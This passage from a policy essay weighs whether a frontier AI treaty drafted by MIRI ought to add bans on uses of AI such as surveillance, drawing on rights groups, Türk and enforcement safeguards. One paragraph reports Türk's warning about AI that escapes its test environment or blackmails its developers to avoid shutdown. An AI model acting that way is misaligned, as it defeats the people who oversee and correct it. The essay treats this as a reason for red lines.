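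Such a government might ignore the ban. But MIRI's agreement would already require the Technical Body's approval for transfers of advanced chips, and the parties could refuse chips to a state that used them for political surveillance. That penalty would work best against countries that buy their chips abroad. It would have little effect on the United States, or on China as its chip industry grows.

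### What rights organisations have asked for

Rights organisations' main demands about AI concern things other than a cap on training. In June 2026 a group of them called on companies and states to stop supplying AI for the military "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare* also asks suppliers to ensure that their other AI systems don't contribute to violations of human rights law. According to CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military*, the signatories include Amnesty International, European Digital Rights and AlgorithmWatch. They doubt that human approval makes targeting safe, because a system may produce targets faster than anyone can review them. They want to halt this use of AI whether the model is small or frontier-scale.

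Amnesty International's *Unlawful by design* (2026) objects to how companies build the models, finding that generative AI based on unlawful web scraping depends on mass invasions of privacy regardless of how people later use it. A compute cap would incidentally prevent some future scraping, but companies could keep using models already trained on scraped data. Amnesty's complaint suggests a need for a rule about training data, which is neither a use ban nor a capability limit. Such a rule might suit a frontier treaty well, since inspectors under MIRI's agreement could already examine the data for any run above 10²² FLOP.

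Türk comes closest to the treaty drafters' concerns. He told the Human Rights Council that AI able to escape its test environment, or to blackmail its developers to avoid being switched off, is "too powerful". He wanted the countries that host AI and supply its parts to agree on red lines, with independent verification. The Next Web observes that the EU's existing bans all concern how people use AI, whereas Türk was describing a limit on what a system may be able to do. He added that governments must consider effects on employment, democracy and the environment, but did not make this a condition of his support for red lines. He warned about digital surveillance in another part of the speech.

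The Human Rights Research Center writes favourably about the Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose examples include both surveillance and self-replicating AI. Bayer, also a rights specialist, would separate these subjects. None of these specialists threatens to oppose a frontier treaty for lacking use bans, so the evidence doesn't show that such a treaty would lose the support of rights groups. They might only take no interest in it, but the treaty would then still lack experienced campaigners.

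The political range of the treaty's present supporters could be a reason to leave use bans out. Miotti lists Susan Rice, a former national security adviser under President Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, among those who have called for a ban on superintelligence. More than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have warned about the danger. People with such different politics can agree that humanity should survive and still disagree about police cameras. Miotti doesn't make this argument, but a campaigner could reasonably fear that a longer list of demands would split the coalition.

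Some evidence suggests that people can agree on a longer list of provisions. The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* combines independent safety standards with criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children. It would also require AI used in medicine, law or finance to meet the duties of those professions. But signing a declaration commits the signatory to much less than ratifying a treaty does, and protecting children is more popular than restraining the police.

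MIRI's drafters expect the United States and China to bring in nearly every other country through influence, access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, sanctions. If so, another country's wish for a surveillance ban would matter little. But a few smaller countries do have leverage. Miotti points out that only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines needed to manufacture the most advanced chips. The Netherlands already applies the EU's use bans, and it could ask for similar bans in the treaty in return for enforcing the treaty's controls on those machines. It is unclear whether it would, since the EU accepted a Council of Europe convention that requires no bans.

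Public opinion may be a stronger reason to include use bans. Scholefield and colleagues think people may demand action only after AI has caused concrete harm, so they want companies to report incidents and citizens to be able to report them too. Many of those reports would probably concern wrongful arrests, refused benefits or fake sexual images. If a treaty did nothing about these harms, its supporters would have trouble turning public anger about them into votes for a limit on training.

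### Limits in return for new powers

The remaining argument is about enforcement. A government could use the treaty's monitoring of researchers, or any screening of what people ask AI models, against its critics. The safeguards that MIRI's drafters suggest do not include limits on governments' own uses of AI in exchange for these powers.

This argument largely supports rights safeguards rather than use bans. If the worry is that officials will misuse a filter installed to find forbidden research, the treaty should restrict the filter, and a ban on scoring tenants would not help. The argument therefore cannot justify importing the EU's whole list of bans.

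But a safeguard that binds only the treaty's inspectors would be too narrow. Suppose a government installs the filter, sends the inspectors everything they ask for and keeps a copy of each citizen's questions. Its interior ministry then uses a language model to search the copies for people who criticise the president. A rule about the inspectors' conduct would not cover the ministry.

A drafter could close this gap by forbidding states to use data, equipment or powers obtained through the treaty to monitor political activity. Like a use ban, the clause would restrict a purpose, but only where the treaty had supplied the means. It would be easier to check than a general surveillance ban because the Technical Body could inspect the filter and record searches made with it. The clause would not stop a ministry that had collected the messages by other means.
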